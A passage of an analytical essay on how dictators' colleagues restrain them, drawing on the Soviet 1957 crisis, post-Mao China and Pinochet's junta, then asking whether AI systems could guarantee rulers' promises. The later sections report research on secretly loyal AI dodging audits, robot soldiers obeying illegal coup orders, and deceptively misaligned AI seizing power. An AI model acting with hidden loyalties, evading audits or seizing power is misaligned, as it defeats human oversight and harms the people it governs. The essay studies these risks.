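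At the full meeting of the Central Committee, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's terror. He read out the insults they had added to a condemned general's plea for his life, and people in the hall shouted "Butchers!" The committee sided with Khrushchev and removed Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from the leadership.

Patronage helps explain the vote. Regional secretaries made up a large part of the Central Committee, and many owed Khrushchev their jobs and their new powers. Molotov later said that Khrushchev had put together his own Central Committee.

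But Khrushchev could not be sure of its support. Many other members were ministers and officials whom the industrial plan would send away from Moscow, and one speaker said that the plotters had counted on them. Molotov was also much more admired. A Soviet editor told President Kennedy that Khrushchev himself thought Molotov would have won 95 percent in a popular vote. Khrushchev did not offer a clear break with the past either. He had attacked Stalin in a secret speech in 1956, but by New Year's Eve he was proudly declaring that "we are all Stalinists".

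Torigian may underrate the disagreements over policy. The accused insisted at the meeting that they had no programme, but they had good reason to say so, because the party had banned factions in 1921 and a shared programme would have helped to prove that they were one. Torigian's evidence from before the fight is better. In March, for example, Molotov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum calling Khrushchev's version of the industrial reform extreme, but he accepted the decision to decentralise.

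Patronage explains how the Central Committee voted better than it explains why the committee got to vote. The committee had the formal right to choose the party's leaders, but in practice it approved what the Presidium had already decided. It had never overturned a Presidium majority, and in 1953 it had not even heard Beria. With Zhukov and the KGB on their side, the seven could have announced Khrushchev's removal and asked the committee for approval afterwards. But if Khrushchev had not had friends among the regional secretaries, the planes might have brought in a hostile committee. The vote also doesn't show how much fear mattered, since everyone in the hall knew by then which side the army was on.

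The Presidium should have been what Myerson calls a strong court, able to bring down a leader as soon as he cheated. Its members had the votes to do so but lacked soldiers who would act on those votes, and several were clearly afraid that Zhukov would have them arrested.

### China after Mao

The Chinese succession of 1976 is a quick check on both accounts. Mao Zedong died that September, and within a month palace guards arrested four radical leaders known as the Gang of Four. The plotters avoided an open vote because the Gang had too many supporters in the Central Committee.

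Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, then lost a longer struggle to Deng Xiaoping. Hua was more willing to share power, and Torigian finds few policy differences between them. Deng had greater standing because he had helped lead some of the civil war's largest campaigns. On 1 August 1977, less than a month after Deng returned to work, a military audience stood and applauded his portrait. The party leadership declared this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the reprimand.

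Old revolutionaries therefore won in China and lost in the Soviet Union, so prestige alone is a poor predictor. In all four contests after Stalin and Mao, the army helped the winner or at least favoured him. Four cases are few, and generals may join whoever looks likely to win, but patronage is no better a predictor. Beria, Malenkov and Hua all lost despite trying to get along with their colleagues.

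Veterans can also restrain a new leader without replacing him. Atherton's *Archetypes of Autocracy* summarises work by Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert, who argue that an "old guard" makes one-man rule less likely. But its members often have to trust one another and act together to restrain a leader. By 2012 many of the elders who had checked Hu Jintao were old or retired, which left Xi Jinping room to concentrate power.

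### Seeing the danger and acting together

Stalin's rivals misjudged him at first. In 1924 the Politburo had seven full members, so any four of the other six could have outvoted him. By 1940 all six were dead. Four had been executed, one had been assassinated and one had killed himself. A flawless adviser would have told Zinoviev in 1924 to fear Stalin more than Trotsky. Lenin had already given almost the same warning, but Zinoviev set it aside because he needed Stalin's help that year.

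By 1926 Zinoviev and Kamenev understood the danger, and trust became the harder problem. Trotsky could hardly rely on two men who had tried to destroy him, and Bukharin preferred Stalin to all three until it was too late. If an outside power could have enforced a pact among the four men in 1925, guaranteeing that none would be the next victim, they might have stopped Stalin while he still needed allies.

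Beria's colleagues managed to act together, but only while they all feared him most. The historian Rudolf Pikhoia considers him the best-informed man in the leadership, yet Beria found no warning of the plot in his files and seems to have been astonished by his arrest. His colleagues plotted against him partly because they feared those files. An AI adviser that gave one leader a similar advantage might also frighten his colleagues if they knew about it.

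The seven men who moved against Khrushchev understood him well enough, but they acted before they had the army's support. Zhukov may have been open to a compromise, since he too disliked Khrushchev's domineering manner and suggested reprimanding him and abolishing the post of first secretary. A good adviser would have told the seven to reach an agreement with Zhukov beforehand. But Zhukov held Molotov and Kaganovich responsible for the deaths of his fellow officers, and they would have had to trust him with the evidence against them. So Zhukov kept Khrushchev in power, and Khrushchev dismissed him in October 1957.

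## Chile, 1973 to 1990: rules that bound a military ruler

In Chile, every member of the ruling junta commanded a force of his own, whereas the Soviet leaders who tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 had a majority but no soldiers who would act on it. On 11 September 1973 the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and their four commanders formed the junta. Over the next sixteen and a half years, their regime executed or secretly killed more than 3,000 people and imprisoned over 40,000 for political reasons.

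General Augusto Pinochet, who commanded the army, became president in 1974, and many people came to believe that he alone held power. Yet when he lost an October 1988 vote on whether he would stay in office, the other commanders refused to help him overturn the result.

### Four signatures

The commanders at first planned to take turns leading the junta, but Pinochet soon ended that plan. Decree-Law 527 of June 1974 gave him executive power, while the junta as a whole kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution. Every law needed the agreement of all four commanders.

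Because laws required a unanimous vote, Pinochet had to satisfy the most reluctant commander every time. If three votes out of four had been enough, he could have passed one law over the navy's objection by winning over the air force and the police, and the next over the police's objection with the navy's help. Unanimity also protected him, because once he was president, the other commanders could not change the law to take the office back without his consent.

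The political scientist Robert Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, argues that the commanders wanted such rules because Chile's three military services had always been independent of one another. His main evidence is the junta's minutes, which record its meetings word for word. For a long time, the people he interviewed doubted that the minutes existed or told him that only Pinochet had them. Then a retired officer, whom Barros promised never to name, lent him the volumes a few at a time.

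Barros first believed that Pinochet ruled alone, but gradually changed his mind as he read the documents. They can't show what Pinochet told a colleague in private, but they are much better evidence of how the four men reached decisions than the rumours and public statements earlier scholars had to rely on.

These rules protected the four commanders from each other but did not protect anyone else. Barros finds that no institution could restrain the commanders when they agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the repression that followed the coup.

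### The removal of Leigh

The air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, was the junta member most willing to oppose Pinochet, and by 1978 he was publicly calling for a timetable for the return to civilian rule. The junta's statute let it replace a member who had become permanently unable to serve. On 24 July 1978, Pinochet and the other two commanders declared that Leigh met this condition and dismissed him, while army troops surrounded air force bases. General Fernando Matthei took Leigh's seat (Lumen Learning's *The Chilean Constitution of 1988* gives only the year of the change), and most of the air force's other generals left the service.

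Leigh's removal is the hardest fact for Barros's argument. A veto is worth little if the other members can remove whoever uses it, and the other three commanders removed Leigh by stretching a clause meant for illness or death. Leigh had aircraft and bases, but he would have had to fight the army to keep his post, and no other commander took his side.

Pinochet needed the navy and the police to agree to General Gustavo Leigh's removal, and he left the air force with its seat and veto on the junta. The navy commander, Admiral José Toribio Merino, may have accepted the dismissal for that reason. Abolishing the seat or giving it to an army officer would have been much more dangerous for Merino. Leigh's successor, Matthei, owed his job to Pinochet and the other two junta members, which makes what he did ten years later more surprising.

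### A constitution that restrained its makers

In the late 1970s Pinochet tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself. According to Barros, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and the 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended the dispute. Voters approved it on 11 September 1980, but the regime held the plebiscite under a state of emergency and without voter rolls, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. The constitution took effect six months later.

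Pinochet received another eight years as president. The four-man junta kept making laws, with a different general in the army's seat. Before Pinochet's term ended, the commanders would propose a candidate for the next one, and voters would accept or reject that candidate.

The constitution also limited the junta, although most people saw it as a way of keeping Pinochet in power until 1997. The junta could no longer amend it at will, and a new constitutional court had to review the most important laws, including those on elections, before they came into force. In September 1985 the court ruled four to three that an independent electoral tribunal must supervise the coming plebiscite. Under the junta's bill, the tribunal would have started work only with the elections after the plebiscite. The junta accepted the ruling, and the laws that followed brought new voter rolls, legal opposition parties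 and party observers at polling stations.

Barros argues that the constitution's drafters mainly wanted to restrain the civilian politicians who would govern after them. They gave the court real powers for that purpose, and the court then used them against the junta. If he is right, the regime created part of the limit on Pinochet without intending to.

### The night of 5 October 1988

On 30 August 1988 the commanders unanimously nominated Pinochet. Country Studies suggests that any who had doubts kept quiet because they believed in military unity. The collegial system was weak at this point, since some commanders had reason for doubt. EBSCO's *Chilean Voters End Pinochet's Military Rule* reports that the navy and air force commanders had begun discussing a transition with the civilian opposition in the mid-1980s.

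Pinochet seems to have planned to stay in power even if he lost the vote. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified US documents, has released intelligence reports from the days before it. In one, an informant quotes him as saying, "I am not leaving, no matter what." His close supporters were reportedly planning to provoke disorder as a pretext for cancelling the vote. American officials warned the Chilean army, the junta and Pinochet against this. On the day of the vote, according to the same informant, the police refused an order that would have let crowds into the centre of the capital.

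The "No" side won by 3,967,579 votes to 3,119,110, according to *1988 Chilean national plebiscite* (2019). That is 56 to 44 percent of the valid votes. Some accounts give 54.7 to 43 percent because they also count blank and spoiled ballots.

The government released an early count that put Pinochet slightly ahead and then almost stopped publishing results. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a US military report, describes what happened next. The government cut the junta's members off from the army's results, so they had to follow the opposition's count. They insisted on seeing Pinochet. To limit what Pinochet could do, Matthei told reporters on his way into the palace after midnight that the "No" seemed to have won.

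When the meeting began at five past one, Pinochet was furious and had a document ready for the others to sign that would have given him extraordinary powers. He spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice, telling Pinochet that he'd had his chance as the official candidate. The police commander, Rodolfo Stange, and the army's own member of the junta, General Humberto Gordon, also refused. The tension was so great that one of Pinochet's aides collapsed with the beginnings of a heart attack.

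The report carries a warning that analysts had not fully evaluated it, and much of it seems to come from Matthei, whom it portrays favorably. It doesn't record Merino's answer. But Matthei's statement to the press is beyond doubt, because the Los Angeles Times (1988) printed it at the time. Pinochet did give way, and left the presidency to an elected successor in March 1990.

### Why a ruler might accept a check

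Roger Myerson argues that a leader gains by giving the "captains" who fight for him the power to bring him down. The numbers in his example can also show how reliable that power has to be. Challengers arrive on average once every five years, a rate of 0.2 a year, and the ruler discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If he and his rivals each have 30 captains, he wins half his battles and must pay each captain 2.5 a year. Out of revenue of 90, that leaves him 15, and his position is worth

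15 / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100.

If the ruler pays nobody, his position is worth 360 when the captains can only desert him at the next challenge, and nothing when they can depose him immediately.

Real colleagues are less reliable than either case assumes. As an addition to Myerson's example, suppose that they depose a cheating ruler at once with probability d, and otherwise leave him to the next challenger. Cheating is then worth 360 × (1 − d), and he keeps his word only if

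360 × (1 − d) ≤ 100, which means d ≥ 0.72.

A check that works half the time would not be enough here. Leigh's removal would have lowered d, because it showed that the other junta members would not always defend a colleague.

Captains who can depose a ruler could also demand a larger share. Myerson considers the extreme case, in which everyone in the ruling group insists on equal rewards. New members then take more from the existing ones, so the group admits fewer of them. In his example, such groups settle at 18 members, compared with 30 captains for a single leader whose court can remove him. The Chilean junta planned to rotate the presidency, so it began closer to the equal group, but it became more like a single leader with a strong court. Under Myerson's theory, the commanders had a reason to accept that change, although Pinochet's ambition is a simpler explanation.

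A strong court works only if its members expect each other to act against the leader, because nobody wants to rebel alone. Myerson therefore treats the group's shared idea of what its leader owes them as a kind of personal constitution for him. A written rule can help by leaving less room for argument about whether he has broken it. Four commanders who disagree about whether the president has become too powerful can still all see that a decree lacks a signature.

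### Why allies need to see the accounts

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations are enough to restrain a ruler when the stakes are this high. In their model, a ruler lacks the power to govern alone, so he promises allies a share of the benefits. In a crisis there is nothing to share, so allies who receive nothing may not know whether the country is in trouble or the ruler has kept their money. They can punish him only by rebelling, as in Svolik's model of a rise like Stalin's. A council or legislature that meets regularly lets them see which explanation is true.

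This simplified version uses invented numbers. The state yields 100 in a good year and nothing in a crisis, which happens one year in five. An honest ruler gives half of the 100 to his allies. They rebel whenever they think he has cheated them, and a rebellion succeeds with probability s. If it fails, everything goes on as before. The discount factor is 0.9, as in earlier examples.

Without a council, the allies rebel every time they go unpaid, including in real crises. An honest ruler earns 40 a year on average but faces a yearly risk of 0.2s of losing office for no fault of his own. With a council, that risk disappears, and his position is worth 40 / 0.1 = 400. In a good year, he can gain 50 by cheating, and he risks losing all his future income with probability s. So he stays honest if

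0.9 × s × 400 ≥ 50, which means s is at least about 14 percent.

Without the council, his position is worth less, so he has less to lose, and by the same calculation s must be at least about 18.5 percent.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Honest ruler's yearly risk without a council | Honest without a council? | Honest with a council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | No | No |
| 15% | 3% | No | Yes |
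| 60% | 12% | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the council makes no difference because the allies can see that the ruler is cheating them but can't do much about it. In the middle row, the council makes power-sharing possible. In the bottom row, the allies could have kept the ruler honest without the council, but it spares him about a one-in-eight chance of losing office each year. Boix and Svolik conclude that institutions help only while allies can still threaten a ruler, and that he will abandon those institutions once he is strong enough.

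The night of the plebiscite fits their account well. Pinochet's government tried to hide the result from the other commanders, but they learned it from the opposition's count. The rules of the 1980s had made that count possible, and each commander had his own forces behind him when he refused. Myerson's account better explains Matthei's statement to the press. Matthei had discussed the danger with Stange beforehand but not with Merino. By telling reporters, he made sure each commander knew that the others and the whole country had also heard the result.

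### The evidence from other dictatorships

Boix and Svolik also test their theory on many countries. They cannot observe the balance of power inside a regime, so they use two indirect signs of it. One is whether a country exports only a few goods, since a ruler who lives off oil presumably needs his allies less. The other is the end of the Cold War, when many dictators lost foreign support. Both are related, in the way their theory predicts, to whether a dictatorship has a legislature. Leaders with institutions also last longer, and economic downturns are less dangerous to them.

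The finding on downturns is the most useful because it matches the mechanism. Allies who can see that the money has run out have less reason to blame the ruler. The other results are easier to explain in other ways. The end of the Cold War also brought pressure for elections, so new legislatures may have been a concession to foreign donors. And rulers who already feel secure may be the ones who tolerate institutions, the objection Thomas Pepinsky raised about the co-opted legislatures discussed in connection with Chad.

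Much of this evidence does not cover Chile. The junta closed the elected congress in 1973 and made the laws itself, so a study that counts only ordinary legislatures would miss the junta, which restrained Pinochet. Chile's experience in the early 1980s is at least consistent with the theory. The economy shrank by about 14 percent in 1982 and large protests followed, but the four commanders stayed together despite their quarrels.

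### Did the rules only serve Pinochet?

Many scholars have described Chile as a one-man dictatorship. As Barros summarizes this view before rejecting it, Pinochet took over the executive, turned the junta into a rubber stamp, and used promotions and retirements to end possible rivals' careers. The constitution, on this view, then kept him in office. *The Case of Pinochet* treats the regime's respect for legal forms as an "elaborate facade of legitimacy". ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014) says that Pinochet imposed the constitution and that it further concentrated his power.

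Much of this is true. Pinochet ended the rotation of the presidency, removed Leigh, and in 1980 received eight more years in office. For the regime's prisoners, the law was certainly a facade. Barros agrees that the junta manipulated the law to deflect foreign criticism of human rights abuses.

But until 1988 the two readings predict nearly the same events, because a ruler who gets most of what he wants under the rules will follow them whether or not they bind him. The predictions differ only when obeying means giving up something he wants, and after he lost the plebiscite, obeying meant giving up the presidency. If the junta had simply approved whatever he wanted, its members would have signed the document he prepared. He also seems to have thought he needed their signatures, since he asked for them even though he commanded the largest force in the country.

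Other pressures could also explain the commanders' refusal. The United States had warned them, nearly every registered voter had taken part, and an attempt to cancel the result might have led to the kind of bloodshed that soldiers often prefer to avoid. The rules therefore don't fully explain the refusal. But these pressures could influence the commanders only because they had a choice, and they had one because Pinochet had never managed to absorb their services or their seats. He was stronger than each of them, as Barros's critics say, but he still needed their support.

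He also kept considerable power after his defeat. The constitution limited the next president's power to dismiss military commanders, and Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. *Power, Rules, and Compliance* (2009) quotes his October 1989 warning that "if someone touches one of my men, the rule of law is over". Keeping the means to protect himself made it easier for him to leave office, as it did for the Myanmar generals who accepted an elected government in 2016.

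### Good design and existing force

A flawless adviser would have helped Pinochet with one large mistake, his decision to stand himself. According to Country Studies, flatterers surrounded him and assured him that only he could save Chile from chaos. Polls in late September pointed to a defeat, and an honest forecast earlier in the year might have persuaded him to let someone else stand. Better advice would not have made Matthei sign. An outside power that enforced every promise would have changed less than in most of the other cases. It could have kept Leigh in his post, but the commanders' own rules and forces already enforced much of what they promised one another.

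Strategy and trust are hard to separate here. Requiring four signatures and having a court review election laws were strategic ideas that a capable adviser could have proposed. These rules made the commanders' promises to each other more believable, so good strategy produced some of the trust. The rules had this effect because each commander already controlled his own service when the junta wrote them. If Saddam Hussein had signed the same statute in 1979, his colleagues would have been no safer.

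A ruler might still be able to create such conditions where they don't exist. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader when they give other elites access to the state, because people in high posts can gradually build supporters and resources of their own. An adviser could tell a new ruler which posts to share. The ruler would then have to leave his colleagues in those posts for years, while they became strong enough to remove him.

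## AI systems as guarantors of a ruler's promises

Pinochet's colleagues could hold him to the rules because each of them commanded a force of his own. The merger in Sudan would have taken that protection away from Hemedti, and Stalin's rivals never had it. An outside power that enforced promises might have changed the outcome in Sudan and the Soviet Union, but none was available. Some researchers think AI systems could help enforce such promises, though no such system exists. More worryingly, AI could also reduce the need for these promises by replacing the people who need reassurance.

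### Programs that read each other

The oldest version of the idea needs only programs that can read text, not AI. Suppose a ruler and a general have made a bargain, and each must decide whether to honour it or cheat. If both honour it, each gets 3. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat.

Now suppose each man must hand his decision to a program, and each program can read the other. The ruler's program honours the bargain if the general's program is identical to it, and otherwise cheats. If the general submits the same program, each man gets 3. If he submits any other program, the ruler's program cheats and the general gets at most 1. Neither man gains by switching programs, so the bargain holds even if neither trusts the other's character, as long as both trust the programs to run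 as written.

Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard worked on such programs in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites all three for the idea that AI agents could serve as commitment devices.

This has been difficult in practice, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. A program that looks for an exact copy of itself will reject one that behaves identically but is written differently. Programs that cooperate once they can prove the other will reciprocate exist only in a specially built logical language. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants could read each other's code, but the three best performers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A program can also simulate its opponent, but if the opponent is simulating it too, neither finishes. One remedy is for each program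 to cooperate occasionally without simulating the other, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

### An experiment with readable strategies

In Glass's own game, strategies are written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, whom economists call the dictator (a non-political term), holds 60 and either splits it equally with a recipient or keeps it all. Before that decision, the dictator's side sees the recipient's written strategy for how to treat others if the roles were reversed. The payoffs have diminishing returns, so 30 is worth 3.43 points and 60 is worth only 4.11. The recipient therefore gains about five times as many points from a split as the dictator gives up.

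Glass used nine strategies, totaling about 500 words. Two ignore the recipient, with one always sharing and the other always taking. The others set conditions. "Mirror" shares with anyone who would share with it. "Cooperation coalition" refuses to share with takers or with anyone who gives to takers. "Chivalry" treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions. For each decision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategy documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then judged the same 81 cases and agreed with the original decision in 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The models acted only as judges, and people had written or chosen the strategies beforehand.

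Mirror came first with 59.06 points, followed by Cooperation coalition with 59.01 and Chivalry with 57.65. Always sharing came eighth with 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common, and conditional cooperators took over across a wide range of payoffs.

This gives some support to the idea that people cooperate more easily when they can read each other's intentions. But the game leaves out the hardest part of a ruler's problem. A colonel who reads a ruler's promise to keep him on worries that the ruler will break it. In the game, players could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the judge applied the published text.

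The tournament also differs from real politics in that everyone took both roles, whereas an imprisoned minister rarely becomes dictator. In Glass's simulations, cooperation also collapsed when half the prize was worth less than half as much as the whole. People don't usually value money this way, but they may value power this way, because a partner with half the army can use it to take the other half.

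The outcome also depended on how the judge read the text. When two copies of Mirror meet, each will share if the other shares and take if the other takes, so the text allows both to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing, which Glass defends as what Mirror's author probably intended. A political agreement would contain many such gaps, and whoever trained the judge would have some influence over how it filled them. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation, but they took from each other because they have different rules for players who are generous to everyone.

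Models may behave differently when they play for themselves. Glass cites a 2026 study by Tewolde and colleagues in which models with stronger reasoning cheated more readily in single encounters. He suggests that readable strategies would change this, but his experiment doesn't test this suggestion.

### Agents that pay and systems that watch

An AI agent could also carry out an agreement directly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses smart contracts, programs that act automatically when certain conditions hold. It predicts that software mechanisms like these will be more useful in the short term than arrangements that depend on physical force or social norms. For instance, a ruler could put money into a smart contract that would pay a general a large sum if he lost his post.

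Software can most easily guarantee a ruler's promise of money when it already controls the money. It could pay a dismissed general's family, but it could not stop soldiers from arresting him. Someone also has to establish that he has lost his post, which may require judgement. Al-Bakr removed Salih Mahdi Ammash by making him an ambassador. A simple program might record this as a transfer between two senior jobs, whereas an AI agent could recognise that Ammash had lost all his influence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that agents able to handle complex conditions could help with contracts that don't cover every case.

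AI might also monitor compliance. In Khartoum, a system with access to both forces' records could have warned each side if the other was preparing an attack, without revealing where the other's units were. Commanders would ordinarily refuse to hand over such records. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI system could earn more trust by committing to erase the private information it receives.

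But monitoring only helps people who can act on what they learn. As in Boix and Svolik's model, allies who are too weak to rebel gain little from seeing the accounts, and an AI monitor would not change that.

### What a guarantee would be worth

In the opening illustration, each of the ruler's 50 supporters needed a place worth 20.18 to stay loyal. Keeping them all cost him about 555 per period when they thought they had a 50 percent chance of lasting from one period to the next, and about 192 when they thought they had a 90 percent chance. If each period is a year, a guarantee that raised their estimate from 50 to 90 percent would save him about 363 a year, more than a third of his revenue.

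Supporters might only half believe in the guarantee. Suppose they think there is a probability p that it is genuine, in which case their chance of lasting is 90 percent, and that otherwise it stays at 50 percent. By the formula in that illustration, a payment of z then makes a place worth

z × [p / 0.19 + (1 − p) / 0.55].

| Belief that the guarantee is genuine | Payment to each supporter | Total bill |
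|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.10 | 555 |
| 20% | 8.05 | 402 |
| 50% | 5.70 | 285 |
| 80% | 4.41 | 221 |
| 100% | 3.83 | 192 |

Even a doubtful guarantee saves a ruler a lot, because a secure place is worth almost three times as much to a supporter as an insecure one with the same pay. Even a worthless guarantee that supporters half believed would save him 270 a year until he was caught. Supporters can work this out too, so the offer alone should not reassure them much.

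The supporters in this example also gain nothing from the guarantee. Their places are worth 20.18 with or without it, because the ruler cuts their pay as their security improves and keeps the difference. To gain, they would need to bargain for part of the saving. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) reaches a similar result with a formal model, which predicts that an autocrat concedes more when uncertainty is spread evenly across his coalition. This gives members a reason to keep their own ranks unstable. Some supporters might therefore prefer an insecure coalition with high pay to a secure one with low pay, at least if dismissal did not mean prison or death.

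### What supporters would have to check

A guarantee would have to meet several conditions to change the odds. First, supporters would have to be able to inspect it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments made through code face problems when others cannot inspect all of the code, or when someone can modify it after the inspection. Modern AI models are especially hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like a contract. A general would have to rely on experts and would want to know who had chosen them. He would also need proof that the system running in the palace was the one they had examined.

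The system might be secretly loyal to the ruler. Tests in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) suggest that outside audits still cannot reliably detect this.

Even an honest AI system is a poor guarantor if the ruler can retrain it or switch it off. Andy Hall, a political economist who studies constitutional design, raises a similar objection in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on what Anthropic calls the constitution of its model Claude. He says of this constitution that "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow" (reprinted in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Hall is criticising a company, but his objection applies with more force to a ruler whose soldiers guard the data centre.

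In the extended version of Myerson's example, a ruler kept his word only if his colleagues would bring him down at least 72 percent of the time when he cheated. An AI guarantor would fall short of that threshold if the ruler had an even chance of disabling it.

Several commanders could share control of the system, so that any change needed their consent, much as laws in Chile needed four signatures. But the Chilean rule worked because each commander already had his own force, and it still did not protect General Leigh when the other three turned on him. Alternatively, foreign engineers could run the system abroad, but the supporters would then depend on a foreign government, which could change its mind or use the system for its own purposes.

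Finally, the system has to control something the ruler cares about, such as the treasury, military communications or weapons. Otherwise it can only report that he has broken his word, which his supporters usually know already. But if it controls enough to bring him down and nobody can switch it off, it becomes the most powerful actor in the country. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems can backfire by leaving no way out when the stakes are high. If such a system misclassified a routine transfer as a purge, it might cut off the army's communications in the middle of a war.

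*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. It could show that it would not want to, or change its options so that it would have no incentive to or would be unable to. The paper calls actions that remove the option altogether foreclosure guarantees. A ruler's supporters have reason to insist on a similar guarantee, because a ruler who planned to drop them later could still make many gestures of goodwill today. Few rulers would agree, because they would be giving up the power they had just seized.

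An AI guarantor would therefore be easiest to set up where no one person controls the hardware, which means among partners who are already fairly well protected from one another. A personalist ruler's subordinates need one much more, but they cannot make him accept it or stop him from dismantling it later. Software could make an existing balance of power more precise and easier to monitor, but it could not create one.

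People outside the bargain could also be worse off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that better cooperation among some parties can come at the expense of everyone else. This happened in Chile, where the rules protected the commanders from each other but did not protect their prisoners. A system that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists extortion among the dangers, and a ruler who could bind himself to punish every deserter's family might need to promise his supporters very little.

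### Replacing the supporters

A ruler may prefer to depend on fewer people. Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and officials, and that a ruler who began with human allies could later replace those allies too. In one of its scenarios, military officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. They train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but do not settle which takes priority. The robots therefore follow some of his illegal orders, including ones that could help him carry out a coup.

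In the opening model, cutting the coalition from 50 to 5 saves the ruler almost nothing by itself, because a challenger could then split the treasury of 1,000 among only five defectors and offer each of them 200 instead of 20. With the chance of lasting at 50 percent, the ruler must pay each supporter about 110, for a total of about 550 instead of 555. However, 45 people who could have resisted him no longer have the means to do so.

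The ruler can pay his supporters less if his robots obey only him. Suppose that five defectors would have a 10 percent chance of overthrowing him, because they cannot turn his robots against him, and that they get nothing if they fail. The challenger's offer is then worth about 20 to each of them, and the ruler can keep all five for about 55 in total. So most of his gain comes from owning weapons that a challenger cannot win over, and very little from having fewer supporters to pay.

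The effects would extend beyond the ruling coalition. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), even autocracies stay partly tied to human needs because they depend on people for labour, taxes and military service. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on how this dependence helped to spread democracy. Governments that needed mass armies often gave citizens the vote. Some scholars see the vote as a commitment device, because people could believe a promise of a fairer share after a war if they would have the power to enforce it. A state with automated forces would have less need to make such a promise. Von Knebel argues that military automation could also make coups less likely and autocracy cheaper to maintain. His literature review and forecasts show why this might happen but not how likely it is.

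### Could such a regime last?

Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the fallen authoritarian leaders in Svolik's data, so the main threat to most dictators would shrink if AI systems did the insiders' work. Commanders could no longer refuse to back the ruler, as the heads of Chile's air force and police did in 1988, or decide a dispute within the leadership, as Zhukov did. Forethought describes the resulting rule as "unprecedentedly stable" and suggests that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future.

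In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes an AI-run institution that understands a constitution, aims to enforce it and has the power to do so. Such a system could solve the succession problem that the Bolsheviks could not. It could also keep enforcing a dictator's rules after everyone who wanted them was dead. MacAskill says he is not very confident that such developments will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to deserve work now.

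Insiders often act because crowds are in the streets or a war is going badly, and a ruler without insiders would still face those threats. Svolik's figures therefore do not show that removing the insiders would remove two-thirds of the danger. The AI systems may also be less dependable than this argument assumes, for several reasons.

A ruler who relies on AI systems to guarantee his promises has to trust whoever built them. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, because they could build systems that secretly serve them. A ruler who replaces his generals with AI systems would depend on a few engineers whose work he probably does not understand, instead of many people he can watch. The systems might also have goals that nobody intended. Forethought accepts that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI could succeed for a while, until the AI systems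 took power for themselves.

Another is physical vulnerability. *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI lets a ruler depend on a smaller coalition but makes him rely on centralised infrastructure that is easy to attack. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another forum essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse and that governments may find mass protests easier to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. Both pieces are short and speculative, but a regime run from a few data centres would have to trust the people who supply the power and repair the equipment until machines could do that work.

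*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further in claiming that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. It argues that AI can move across borders however strong a country's security agency is, and that legal punishment does not deter software the way it deters people. This may be a serious problem for a government facing autonomous systems it did not build. The argument applies less to a ruler's own systems, which he would hope to control through training instead of punishment. The essay also concedes that AI might strengthen these regimes.

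The most immediate obstacle is that the ruler still needs his soldiers while he is replacing them with machines. Officers who expect to be powerless afterwards, like Hemedti before the merger in Sudan, have little reason to believe a promise of generous treatment. They therefore have a reason to refuse the machines, or to act against the ruler before the machines arrive.

The officers may not see it in time. Forethought expects competition between countries to drive much of the automation, so each purchase may look like ordinary modernisation, just as each of Stalin's appointments could look like ordinary administration. It recommends safeguards that are meant to work before that point. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup, and AI developers would train models to follow the law. Some current models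 already refuse certain requests for help in taking power.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A ruler's supporters would likewise have to demand a share in controlling the machines while he still needs their soldiers, because he would have little reason to agree once the machines had replaced those soldiers.

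## How current AI models answer requests for help in taking power

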